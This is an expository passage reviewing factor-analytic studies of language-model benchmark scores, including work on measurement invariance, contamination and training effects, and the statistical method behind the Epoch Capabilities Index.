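Ilić and Gignac repeated the analysis more carefully in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, removed near-duplicates until 591 were left, and chose twelve tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human tests.

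Ilić and Gignac did not find the four expected abilities. The model that included them produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a one-factor model fitted poorly, even though parallel analysis had suggested a single factor. They obtained an acceptable fit by combining a general factor with a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and by allowing extra overlap between three pairs of tests. They made some of these adjustments after seeing the data, so the exact structure is less certain. In the final model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

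Some of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain little noise, which raises the correlations between tests. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also acknowledge that the battery was narrow and had no spatial tests, which may have inflated the general factor.

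These early results are now mostly of historical interest. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025 because its benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic skills of newer models.

### Newer models and wider sets of tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

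The researchers then gave ten recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The first was Raven's matrices. In the second, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. In the third, it had to sort cards by an unstated rule that changed without warning. Each test came in text and image versions.

The combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. For the image version of Raven's matrices, the correlation was only 0.09. With only ten models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.50 to 0.97 for the first correlation and from about −0.57 to 0.68 for the second, so the second result is compatible with a fairly strong relationship or with none. The models generally did much worse with images than with text. On one of the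 box-searching tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with only images and 0.99 when it also had a text description.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report a much larger number of factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarisation, dialogue, law and medicine, and kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Two models had markedly different profiles across the eight factors despite almost identical ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

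Kaiser's rule is a weak guide to the number of factors in a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. Purely random scores would produce about eighteen eigenvalues above one, and the largest would exceed three. Real data with a strong first factor leave less variance to produce such eigenvalues by chance, but some of the smaller factors may still be unreliable. For example, the highest positive loading on the factor that Maimon and colleagues call social and ethical judgment is 0.38. However, all eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, which would be unlikely if the factors were pure noise.

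The eight skill factors predicted people's votes no better than a simple average of task scores. Among the 13 models that also had Arena ratings, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those ratings, compared with about 0.86 for the average of the task scores. Skill profiles are more useful for choosing a model for a particular job than for predicting overall popularity.

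### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% by all three |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% by the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | about 85% by all eight |

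Part of the disagreement is about method. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, which, as Ilić points out, makes it mathematically impossible to find a general factor. Whatever the tasks have in common gets divided among the eight, so finding them this way is not evidence against a general factor.

Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlated at 0.22. By Spearman's formula, comprehension's squared loading on a general factor above the three is 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1. The estimate is rough with only 29 models, but it suggests that the comprehension factor was nearly the same as a general factor. Comprehension was also the factor most closely related to model size.

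*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, yet parallel analysis supported up to three factors. Both results can hold because a second factor can be real even if it explains little of the total variance.

The choice of models matters because correlations depend on how much the models differ. Ilić's sample ran from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, and when some models can barely form a sentence, nearly every test will rank the rest above them. Suppose a single factor with equal loadings produces the average correlation of 0.84. Among models whose general ability varies only half as much, the same tests would correlate at

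(0.84 × 0.25) / (0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16) = 0.57

Scores on the tests would correlate less strongly because the models would differ less in general ability, not because the tests were worse or the models more specialised.

The choice of benchmarks can have as large an effect. Most of Ilić's subtests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, so the general factor largely measured how well models answer exam questions. Ilić and Gignac also relied heavily on MMLU. Their composites for ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to being one test counted three times. Maimon and colleagues included many tasks with long documents or free-form answers, so additional factors could appear.

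None of the five studies controlled for model size or release date when extracting its factors, although three checked afterwards how the factors related to size. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work on interrelated factors also left out training data and model family. The main objection to the general factor is based on these omissions.

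### Shared ancestors, shared data and scale

Language models are less independent of one another than the people in a psychologist's sample usually are. Many models on a public leaderboard were made by fine-tuning, or training a little further, one of a few base models. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same internet text. A general factor may therefore reflect which base model each model was built from, or how much computing power its developer could afford.

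Shared base models make the results less certain without necessarily raising the correlations. If all 591 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of average size, 0.73, would run from 0.69 to 0.77. If they all descended from 30 base models and fine-tuning had changed little, the sample would carry about as much information as 30 models, and the interval would run from 0.50 to 0.86. Popular base models would also be counted many times, so their particular strengths would shape the factors.

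Ilić and Gignac anticipated this objection. They removed 85% of their original models, and their results were very similar in samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591. They add that models can differ in many ways besides architecture, size and training data, including how long they were trained and how they split text into pieces. In their view, the smallest sample roughly represents the distinct models available in the first half of 2024.

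The agreement between the three samples shows that near-identical copies did not produce the general factor, but it only partly addresses the possibility that shared ancestry did. The last filter removed models that had the same number of parameters and similar names, so two descendants of one base model could both pass if their makers had given them different enough names. All three samples could therefore still contain the same families.

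Scale is harder to rule out. In the sample of 591, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the relationship flattened among larger models. With the average loading of 0.81, a typical test would correlate with size at about 0.44. Controlling for size would then lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to

(0.73 − 0.44²) / (1 − 0.44²) = 0.67

So parameter count explains rather little of the positive manifold. But it is a poor measure of the computing power used to train a model, because a developer can train one model on ten times as much text as another of the same size. If a better measure correlated at 0.9 with the general factor, the same calculation would give about 0.42. The available data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

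One can also accept that scale produces the general factor and still regard the factor as real. Ilić and Gignac compare parameters to the density of neurons in animal brains, and see size as one cause of general ability. Computing power can improve many skills at once, just as some psychologists think a property of the brain does in people. The cause of the factor hardly matters when ranking a small model against a very large one, but it matters much more when comparing models built with similar amounts of computing power, because scale then explains little of the difference between them.

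Ilić and Gignac are more cautious about whether the factor is intelligence. They distinguish general ability, which is the ability to solve new problems, from general achievement, which is expertise gained through training. A model that has read millions of exam questions may do well on an exam without being good at anything unfamiliar. They use the neutral term "artificial general ability" and leave open which of the two the factor represents.

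If the factor is mostly a capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, models with higher composite scores should do better on tasks they weren't trained to do. If it is mostly achievement, the composite summarises what developers have chosen to teach, and a model's performance on an untested skill depends on whether its developer taught that too. Developers whose models have similar composite scores could make different choices about what to teach.

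### Adding size to the factor model

Kearns tried to separate scale from ability using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice problems such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and evaluating logical formulas. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each subtask's scores from model size, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size accounted for some of the positive correlation between subtasks, but most of it remained.

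The thesis then combines factor analysis with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or computing power. In this "structured capabilities" model, each underlying ability depends partly on size:

f = w · log(n) + u

where n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on that ability, and u is the model's departure from what its size predicts. The abilities then determine the benchmark scores through loadings, as in ordinary factor analysis.

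Kearns also transformed the scores, because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. If c is the score from guessing, the transformation is proportional to

log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

On a two-choice test, where c is 0.5, a rise from 0.60 to 0.68 counts as 0.81 units. An equal rise from 0.90 to 0.98 counts as 1.79 units, because gains are harder to make near the maximum.

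Ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores gave a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the explained variance. The structured model gave two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion and was a proxy for model size.

The thesis's own comparisons don't fully support that conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so nearly all of the change came from the transformation. Adding size improved two indices that reward simplicity as well as fit, but slightly worsened the measures of overall fit. A straight-line method had probably forced tasks of different difficulty into one factor. Model size explained 47% of that factor's variance, so the two were related but not identical.

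Kearns also tested how well the factors predict scores. For each subtask, he estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining subtask to learn how scores related to those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. He compared this method with an observational scaling law, which predicts scores from principal components instead of factors.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
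|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the two methods were equally good and the subtasks independent, one method would do better on at least 12 by chance about 36% of the time. About 70% of the difference in total error came from a single subtask, on working out when events could have happened. The structured model also used transformed scores throughout, while the other method extracted its components from raw scores, so the transformation may explain part of any advantage.

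Both methods predicted much better than size alone, which is better evidence that benchmark results contain useful information beyond parameter count. The word "unseen" could mislead, though, because all 19 subtasks belonged to one benchmark and both methods had access to most models' scores on the subtask they were predicting. This resembles forecasting how well stronger models will do on a test that weaker ones have already taken, and it does not show that anyone could predict an ability for which no scores exist.

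### What a high share implies for an untested ability

A factor that explains a high share of the variance in a set of benchmarks helps predict an untested ability if that ability resembles those benchmarks. When one factor explains 75% of the variance, a typical benchmark correlates with it at about 0.87, the square root of 0.75, and a similar new benchmark should too. A model's score on the new benchmark would still typically differ from its predicted score by about half a standard deviation, the square root of the unexplained 0.25.

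An estimate of an untested ability from a composite benchmark score depends on that ability resembling the tested ones. The share of variance the composite explains cannot establish this resemblance, because it is calculated entirely from correlations among the benchmarks. A composite could explain 75% of the variance in the benchmark scores and have any correlation, from −1 to 1, with an ability the benchmarks do not measure.

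Even when one factor explains most of the variance in a set of tests, a test outside the set can correlate weakly with one inside it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. Yet one of the five, the coding test HumanEval, correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge exam outside the five. Two sets of tests can also each have a strong factor. When *AGC-Bench* controlled for models' fluid reasoning, the variance explained by its creativity factor fell only from 81.5% to 76.8%. A good reasoning score would therefore leave much of that factor unpredicted, although both sets of tests might still depend on scale.

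A principal component can explain most of the variance in a set of benchmarks and still predict one of them poorly. Suppose nine knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.9, and a hacking test correlates with each of them at 0.3. The first principal component explains 83% of the variance across the ten tests, including about 91% of the variance in each knowledge test but only 12% in the hacking test. If the analyst drops the hacking test, the overall share rises to 91%, and the composite appears to have improved.

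## Measurement invariance: whether a score means the same in different test-takers

An analyst who puts hundreds of models into one table assumes that a given score reflects the same ability in all of them. This condition is called measurement invariance, and it came up earlier with autistic children's IQ scores. If it fails for AI models, two models with the same composite score may differ in the underlying ability, and a formula that predicts a dangerous ability well for one kind of model can be badly wrong for another.

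### How researchers test for it

The standard definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith, who published it in 1993. Let Y be a test score, η the ability behind it and v the group that the test-taker belongs to. The test is measurement invariant if

f(Y | η, v) = f(Y | η)

where f is the distribution of scores. In other words, test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in average ability, and therefore in average score.

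Nobody can observe η directly, so researchers usually check the condition with a factor model. The score on each test is

Y = τ + λη + ε

The loading λ is how many points the score rises per unit of ability. The intercept τ is the expected score when η is zero, and ε is the remainder. Researchers fit this model to both groups at once and then make it stricter in steps. They first require the same tests to load on the same factors. They then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts, while letting the groups differ in average ability. Full invariance also requires the remainders to have equal variance. If a step makes the model fit the data clearly worse, invariance fails at that step.

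Many researchers test whether factor loadings are equal across groups but don't test the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, report that only 27 of 110 invariance studies published in 2005 tested the intercepts.

Equal loadings are not enough to make scores comparable. Suppose scores on a coding test follow Y = 50 + 10η in one group of models, where Y is the score and η is ability. A second group has practised on similar problems, so its scores follow Y = 58 + 10η. If a model from each group scores 70, the first has an ability of (70 − 50)/10 = 2 and the second has an ability of (70 − 58)/10 = 1.2.

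We can detect the shift when the coding test is one of several. If the groups differed only in ability, the gap between them on each test would be proportional to that test's loading. For example, if the second group were 0.5 units more able on average, its average score on each test would be higher by 0.5 times the loading.

| Test | Loading | Gap due to ability | Observed gap | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
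| Knowledge | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Coding | 10 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

The eight unexplained points are the difference in intercepts. However, this method can only detect help that is uneven across the tests. If practice had raised all three scores in proportion to their loadings, the data would look exactly as if the second group had more ability.

### Rising IQ scores and a biased children's test

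Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, often by about three points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) compared earlier and later generations on five sets of tests. Measurement invariance did not hold, because some subtest scores had changed by amounts that a change in the underlying common factors could not explain.

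So a 15-point gain between generations doesn't mean the later generation is more intelligent in the sense that one person is more intelligent than another of the same age. Some of the gain may be a real increase in intelligence, and some may come from narrower skills or familiarity with tests. Comparisons within one generation can still be fair, because its members share whatever shifted the intercepts.

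Invariance sometimes holds over time. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found that scores for reasoning with figures fell on a test that worked the same way across the decade. This makes the fall much easier to interpret as a real decline in this ability.

Intercept differences can also be large when the loadings are equal. A Dutch team had tested a children's IQ test called the RAKIT for bias against immigrants' children, found equal loadings and reported little bias. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the scores of 131 seven-year-olds of Turkish or Moroccan descent and 196 from the Dutch majority. Three of the twelve subtests had lower intercepts for the minority children. These tested vocabulary, storytelling and learning names, some of them from Dutch fairy tales. Together,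 the lower intercepts reduced the minority children's IQ scores by about 7 points. Dutch schools used cut-offs such as 70 and 85 to select children for special education, so a minority child whose ability corresponded to an IQ of 90 could score below 85.

Whether a shift counts as bias depends on what the tester wants to measure. Unfamiliarity with Dutch words distorts a measure of general intelligence, but it is a real difference in ability if the tester wants to measure Dutch vocabulary. Likewise, evaluators of AI models may want to know about a skill that would count as a distortion in a measure of general ability.

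### How training shifts a model's scores

For language models, the groupings most likely to matter are model families from different developers, models with and without training on material like the test, and reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's own questions. Suppose the model has memorised a share c of the answers, and would otherwise get a share Y of the questions right. Its expected score is then

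c + (1 − c)Y

Suppose contamination lets a model answer a share c of the questions correctly regardless of its ability. With c at 0.2, a model that would otherwise score 40% gets 52%, and one that would score 80% gets 84%. If the uncontaminated score is Y = τ + λη, where η is ability, contamination raises the intercept from τ to c + (1 − c)τ and lowers the loading from λ to (1 − c)λ. It therefore raises weak models' scores most and makes the benchmark worse at telling models apart.

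Targeted training means practising on the same kind of task as a benchmark without seeing the actual questions. The model really does get better at the benchmark, but it may not improve at anything else. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. Raising a model's law score by 20 percentage points adds 2.5 points to its total, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.4. They think it absurd to call the model that improved in law more generally intelligent for this reason, and conclude that nobody can assume invariance between models.

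The mix of subjects in a test can affect which models rank highest, even when abilities in those subjects correlate very closely. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other MMLU subjects across 1,000 open models. Yet picking the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics.

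Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, measured how some kinds of training shift scores. They analysed more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from Hugging Face's leaderboard. In their model, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b))

where g is general ability, sₖ is the skill specific to benchmark k, b is the question's difficulty, and a₀ and aₖ are the weights on the two abilities. They then estimated how g and each sₖ varied with a model's size and training.

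Models instruction-tuned for chat were 1.82 units higher on the skill specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 1.03 units lower on the skill specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The MuSR estimate was less stable. For a question with aₖ = 1 that a model would otherwise get right half the time, the first shift raises the chance of a correct answer to 86% and the second lowers it to 26%. The intercepts are therefore unequal, meaning that two models with equal general ability can have quite different expected scores.

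Hardy and colleagues also attribute about 9% of the variation in scores to who contributed the model, more than to its architecture (4%) and type of tuning (2%) combined. Differences in benchmark difficulty account for 43%, and excluding them raises the contributor's share to about 15%. That share probably reflects training data and tuning methods that the leaderboard didn't record.

Hardy and colleagues also reranked the models by g after adjusting for these influences. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% remained in it. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.86 would keep about half of that group in place, so the rankings disagreed unusually sharply at the top. This is partly because ranking by g ignores skills specific to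 one benchmark, and may also be because contributors tuned their models to win. Either way, a high leaderboard position was poor evidence of exceptional general ability. It is less clear whether this applies to the large developers' best models, because most entries on this leaderboard were adaptations of a few open models.

Reasoning training may not shift scores in a consistent direction either. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) measured how often models withdraw their answers. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, withdrew 94.6% of its correct answers, compared with 6.7% for the company's V3.2. Between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, however, the reasoning version withdrew fewer. On a test that gives no credit for withdrawn answers, a model that knows 80% of the answers would score 75% at V3.2's withdrawal rate and 4% at R1's. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, and the DeepSeek pair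 differs in more than reasoning training, but they are a reason to doubt that one correction would suit all reasoning models.

AI researchers have one remedy that psychologists lack. They can give every model the same additional training on the test's kind of task before comparing results, as Sühr and colleagues point out. This reduces the advantage of models whose developers had already trained them on such tasks, but it also changes the models being compared.

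### Direct tests on language models

Researchers can also test invariance one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran such a test on about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models answered school mathematics problems in eleven languages and MMLU questions in seven. The researchers used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty in each language. Because some languages are harder for models overall, the researchers put the languages on a common scale, using the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty rankings. They then checked whether each remaining question was easier or harder than in English by more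 than chance would explain.

The differences between languages came from particular questions and not just from some languages being harder overall. Difficulty rankings in mathematics correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. A question's ability to separate strong models from weak ones was even less stable across languages than its difficulty.

The same models took every version of the test, so these are failures of invariance between versions. Some may come from faulty translations, and a statistically detectable shift can be small. Still, the result shows that a question's difficulty for language models can change even when its content hardly does. Fewer studies have tested invariance between different kinds of model, and the clearest of them concerns personality.

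*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as particular people would. When the models worked from demographic details, 16 to 22 of the 44 items had different loadings in each pair of models. Invariance therefore failed for over a third of the questionnaire at the second step, before intercepts are compared. Personality items have no correct answers, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to tests of ability.

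Psychologists designed their tests for people, so giving them to language models raises a more basic problem. Sühr and colleagues found that the loadings of a personality test differed between people and a language model. Someone could still score the model with the human scoring key, but without comparable loadings the score doesn't mean what it would for a person.

Similar average scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in models and humans. Personality questionnaires often reverse half their items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" counts towards extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against it. A model that answers 4 on a five-point scale to everything will score 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look normal. *Challenging the Validity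 of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore checks invariance through the loadings. The same caution applies to IQ tests and professional exams, even though those have correct answers. For example, an exam that predicts how well a law graduate will do the job may not predict how well a model will do it.

### When the models and the tests both change

Generations of AI models differ, as generations of people do, but tests for models change much faster. Once the best models score above 90% on a benchmark, it barely distinguishes them, and researchers move on to a harder one. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tracks this process across 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Scores exist for only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because few people run old benchmarks on new models and many old models were never tested on newer benchmarks.

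Krakauer divided the models into four periods and calculated how much of the variance in four benchmarks the first principal component explained. The benchmarks were MMLU, two mathematics tests and the coding test HumanEval.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
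| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks models improved at everything together in 2023 because developers were all scaling up the same recipe. The general factor then weakened as developers tried different designs, especially once reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% in the last period is close to what chance would give. Scores on the older benchmarks were also nearing the maximum by then, which tends to weaken correlations whether or not models have become more specialised.

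The results are much steadier when the periods are pooled. When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance in the four benchmarks, and the benchmarks' weights on it hardly changed. Release dates account for part of this shared variance. On a set of five benchmarks, removing a linear trend in release date reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

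The fifth benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With it included, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, whereas no model had rotated the four-benchmark component by more than 0.57 degrees. A harder test can evidently reveal differences that the older ones missed. But the weights before and after a 6.4-degree rotation have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so the composite would have changed very little.

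Krakauer also found that after he removed the first component, the ten correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the average is almost entirely a result of the method. The five weights were nearly equal, so removing the component was much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative. The harder mathematics test and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and the easier mathematics test and HumanEval at 0.53.

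None of these calculations can reveal a shift in intercepts, because correlations don't depend on the average score on each benchmark. To detect a shift, researchers would need benchmarks that both old and new models have taken and that separate the models within each group. Benchmarks stop separating models as scores approach the maximum. An index that links old benchmarks to new ones, as Epoch AI's does, has to assume that each benchmark's difficulty is the same for every model.

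### Applying a threshold to a new kind of model

Suppose evaluators study ordinary chat models and find that the composite G correlates at 0.9 with cyber ability H. By the earlier formula, a model with G = 1 then has an 8% chance of exceeding a capability threshold at H = 1.5. The evaluators apply this estimate to reasoning models, whose cyber ability happens to be half a standard deviation higher at every level of G:

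H = 0.9G + 0.5 + 0.44E

The chance for a reasoning model with G = 1 is about 41%, five times the evaluators' estimate.

Evaluators can also overstate the danger. If contamination has raised a model's composite from 0.5 to 1 without improving any of its abilities, the true chance is about 0.8%, a tenth of their estimate.

Testing more chat models would not expose either mistake, because every model in the new group shares the shift. Evaluators have to test some models of the new kind directly for the dangerous ability. With four independent models, the standard error of the estimated shift would be 0.44/√4, or 0.22, which is enough to suggest a shift of 0.5 but not to measure it precisely. Four models from one developer would provide less information. *Screen Before You Interpret* recommends comparing models within their own family as well as against general thresholds.

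Evaluators also need to be careful when correcting a shift. An unexpectedly high score on a cyber benchmark distorts a measure of general ability, and the usual correction would subtract it. But if the score reflects real skill at attacking computer systems, the correction would remove the warning. Fresh tasks can help evaluators tell real skill from memorisation, since memorised answers are no use on a system the model has never seen.

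## The Epoch Capabilities Index and what it leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each language model a single number for general ability, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Most benchmarks stop separating the best models within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The index combines older, easier benchmarks with newer, harder ones, so it can compare models from different years.

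Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Google DeepMind paid for the work and some of its safety researchers took part, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. Ho and colleagues admit that describing a model by one number oversimplifies it, but they think it is worth doing because it uses existing scores and produces a plausible ranking.

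### How scores become one number

In the formula given earlier, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

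| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model with a capability score of 150 has a predicted score of σ(0.08 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.368) ≈ 0.59 on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966) ≈ 0.72 on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

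To estimate a model's capability, one runs the formula backwards. A score of s implies

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

so a score of 72% implies a capability of about 150 if the test was ARC-AGI and 157 if it was WeirdML. Suppose a model scores 72% on both, and both tests are equally noisy. The best single estimate is then about 151. It lies much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because a small change in capability moves ARC-AGI scores a lot, which makes them more informative.

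A benchmark's influence on the index therefore depends on how sharply its scores track general capability, regardless of how important the skill is. If a benchmark's results mostly disagree with those of the other benchmarks, the fitting procedure will give it a shallow slope or a high noise level, and it will hardly affect any model's score, like the hacking test among nine knowledge tests in the earlier example.

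The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

### Gaps in the data and the size of the error

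Most models have never taken most of the benchmarks. The index estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores that exist, without filling in the missing ones. It relies on overlaps, such as a model that took two tests, to put the results on one scale. Suppose an old model scored 60% on an easy test and a new model scored 60% on a hard one. A third model took both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's capability is 22 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 36 points more difficult than the easy one, and the new model is 36 points more capable than the old one, although those two models have no test in common.

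A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score, because results near either end give little information about its ability. Developers can also choose which results to publish. To reduce the effect of this selection, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which report them whether or not they make the developer look good.

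In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it measures uncertainty in ECI scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The published score is the mean of that range, with a 90% credible interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

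The new method also assumes that scores are noisiest in the middle of a benchmark's range. If the typical error is 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%, it is 6 percentage points for one expected to score 90%. No finite capability predicts a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records perfect scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 11 index points higher than a score of 99% does, which is most of a year's progress. A model's other results will make the change in its overall estimate smaller.

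Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change of method moved scores for models better than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. They put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, at 174, above the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A trend that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models, using the old method, predicted a score of about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend.

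Gaps between leading models' scores are often smaller than the uncertainty in those scores. In August 2026, the top four models were within 1.5 points of one another, and each score had an uncertainty interval about six points wide. Bogaart and colleagues can now express such comparisons as probabilities, giving Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

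Differences in particular skills can also be larger than differences in the index. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a general score of 170. When Astra came out, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores:

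| | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

A buyer who chose a programmer by the general score would have picked the weaker one. (Astra's general score has since risen to 169, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive and has changed its method.)

### How well it tracks other measures

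The index works well over longer periods because it includes older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K (a set of primary-school mathematics problems), which extend the record back to models that would score close to zero on anything current. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the index's rankings broadly match users' experience. The paper adds that the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because almost no model has done well on them yet and the data come from the flat bottom of the curve.

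Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect an acceleration in AI progress. They simulated benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and could reliably detect the change within two to three months.

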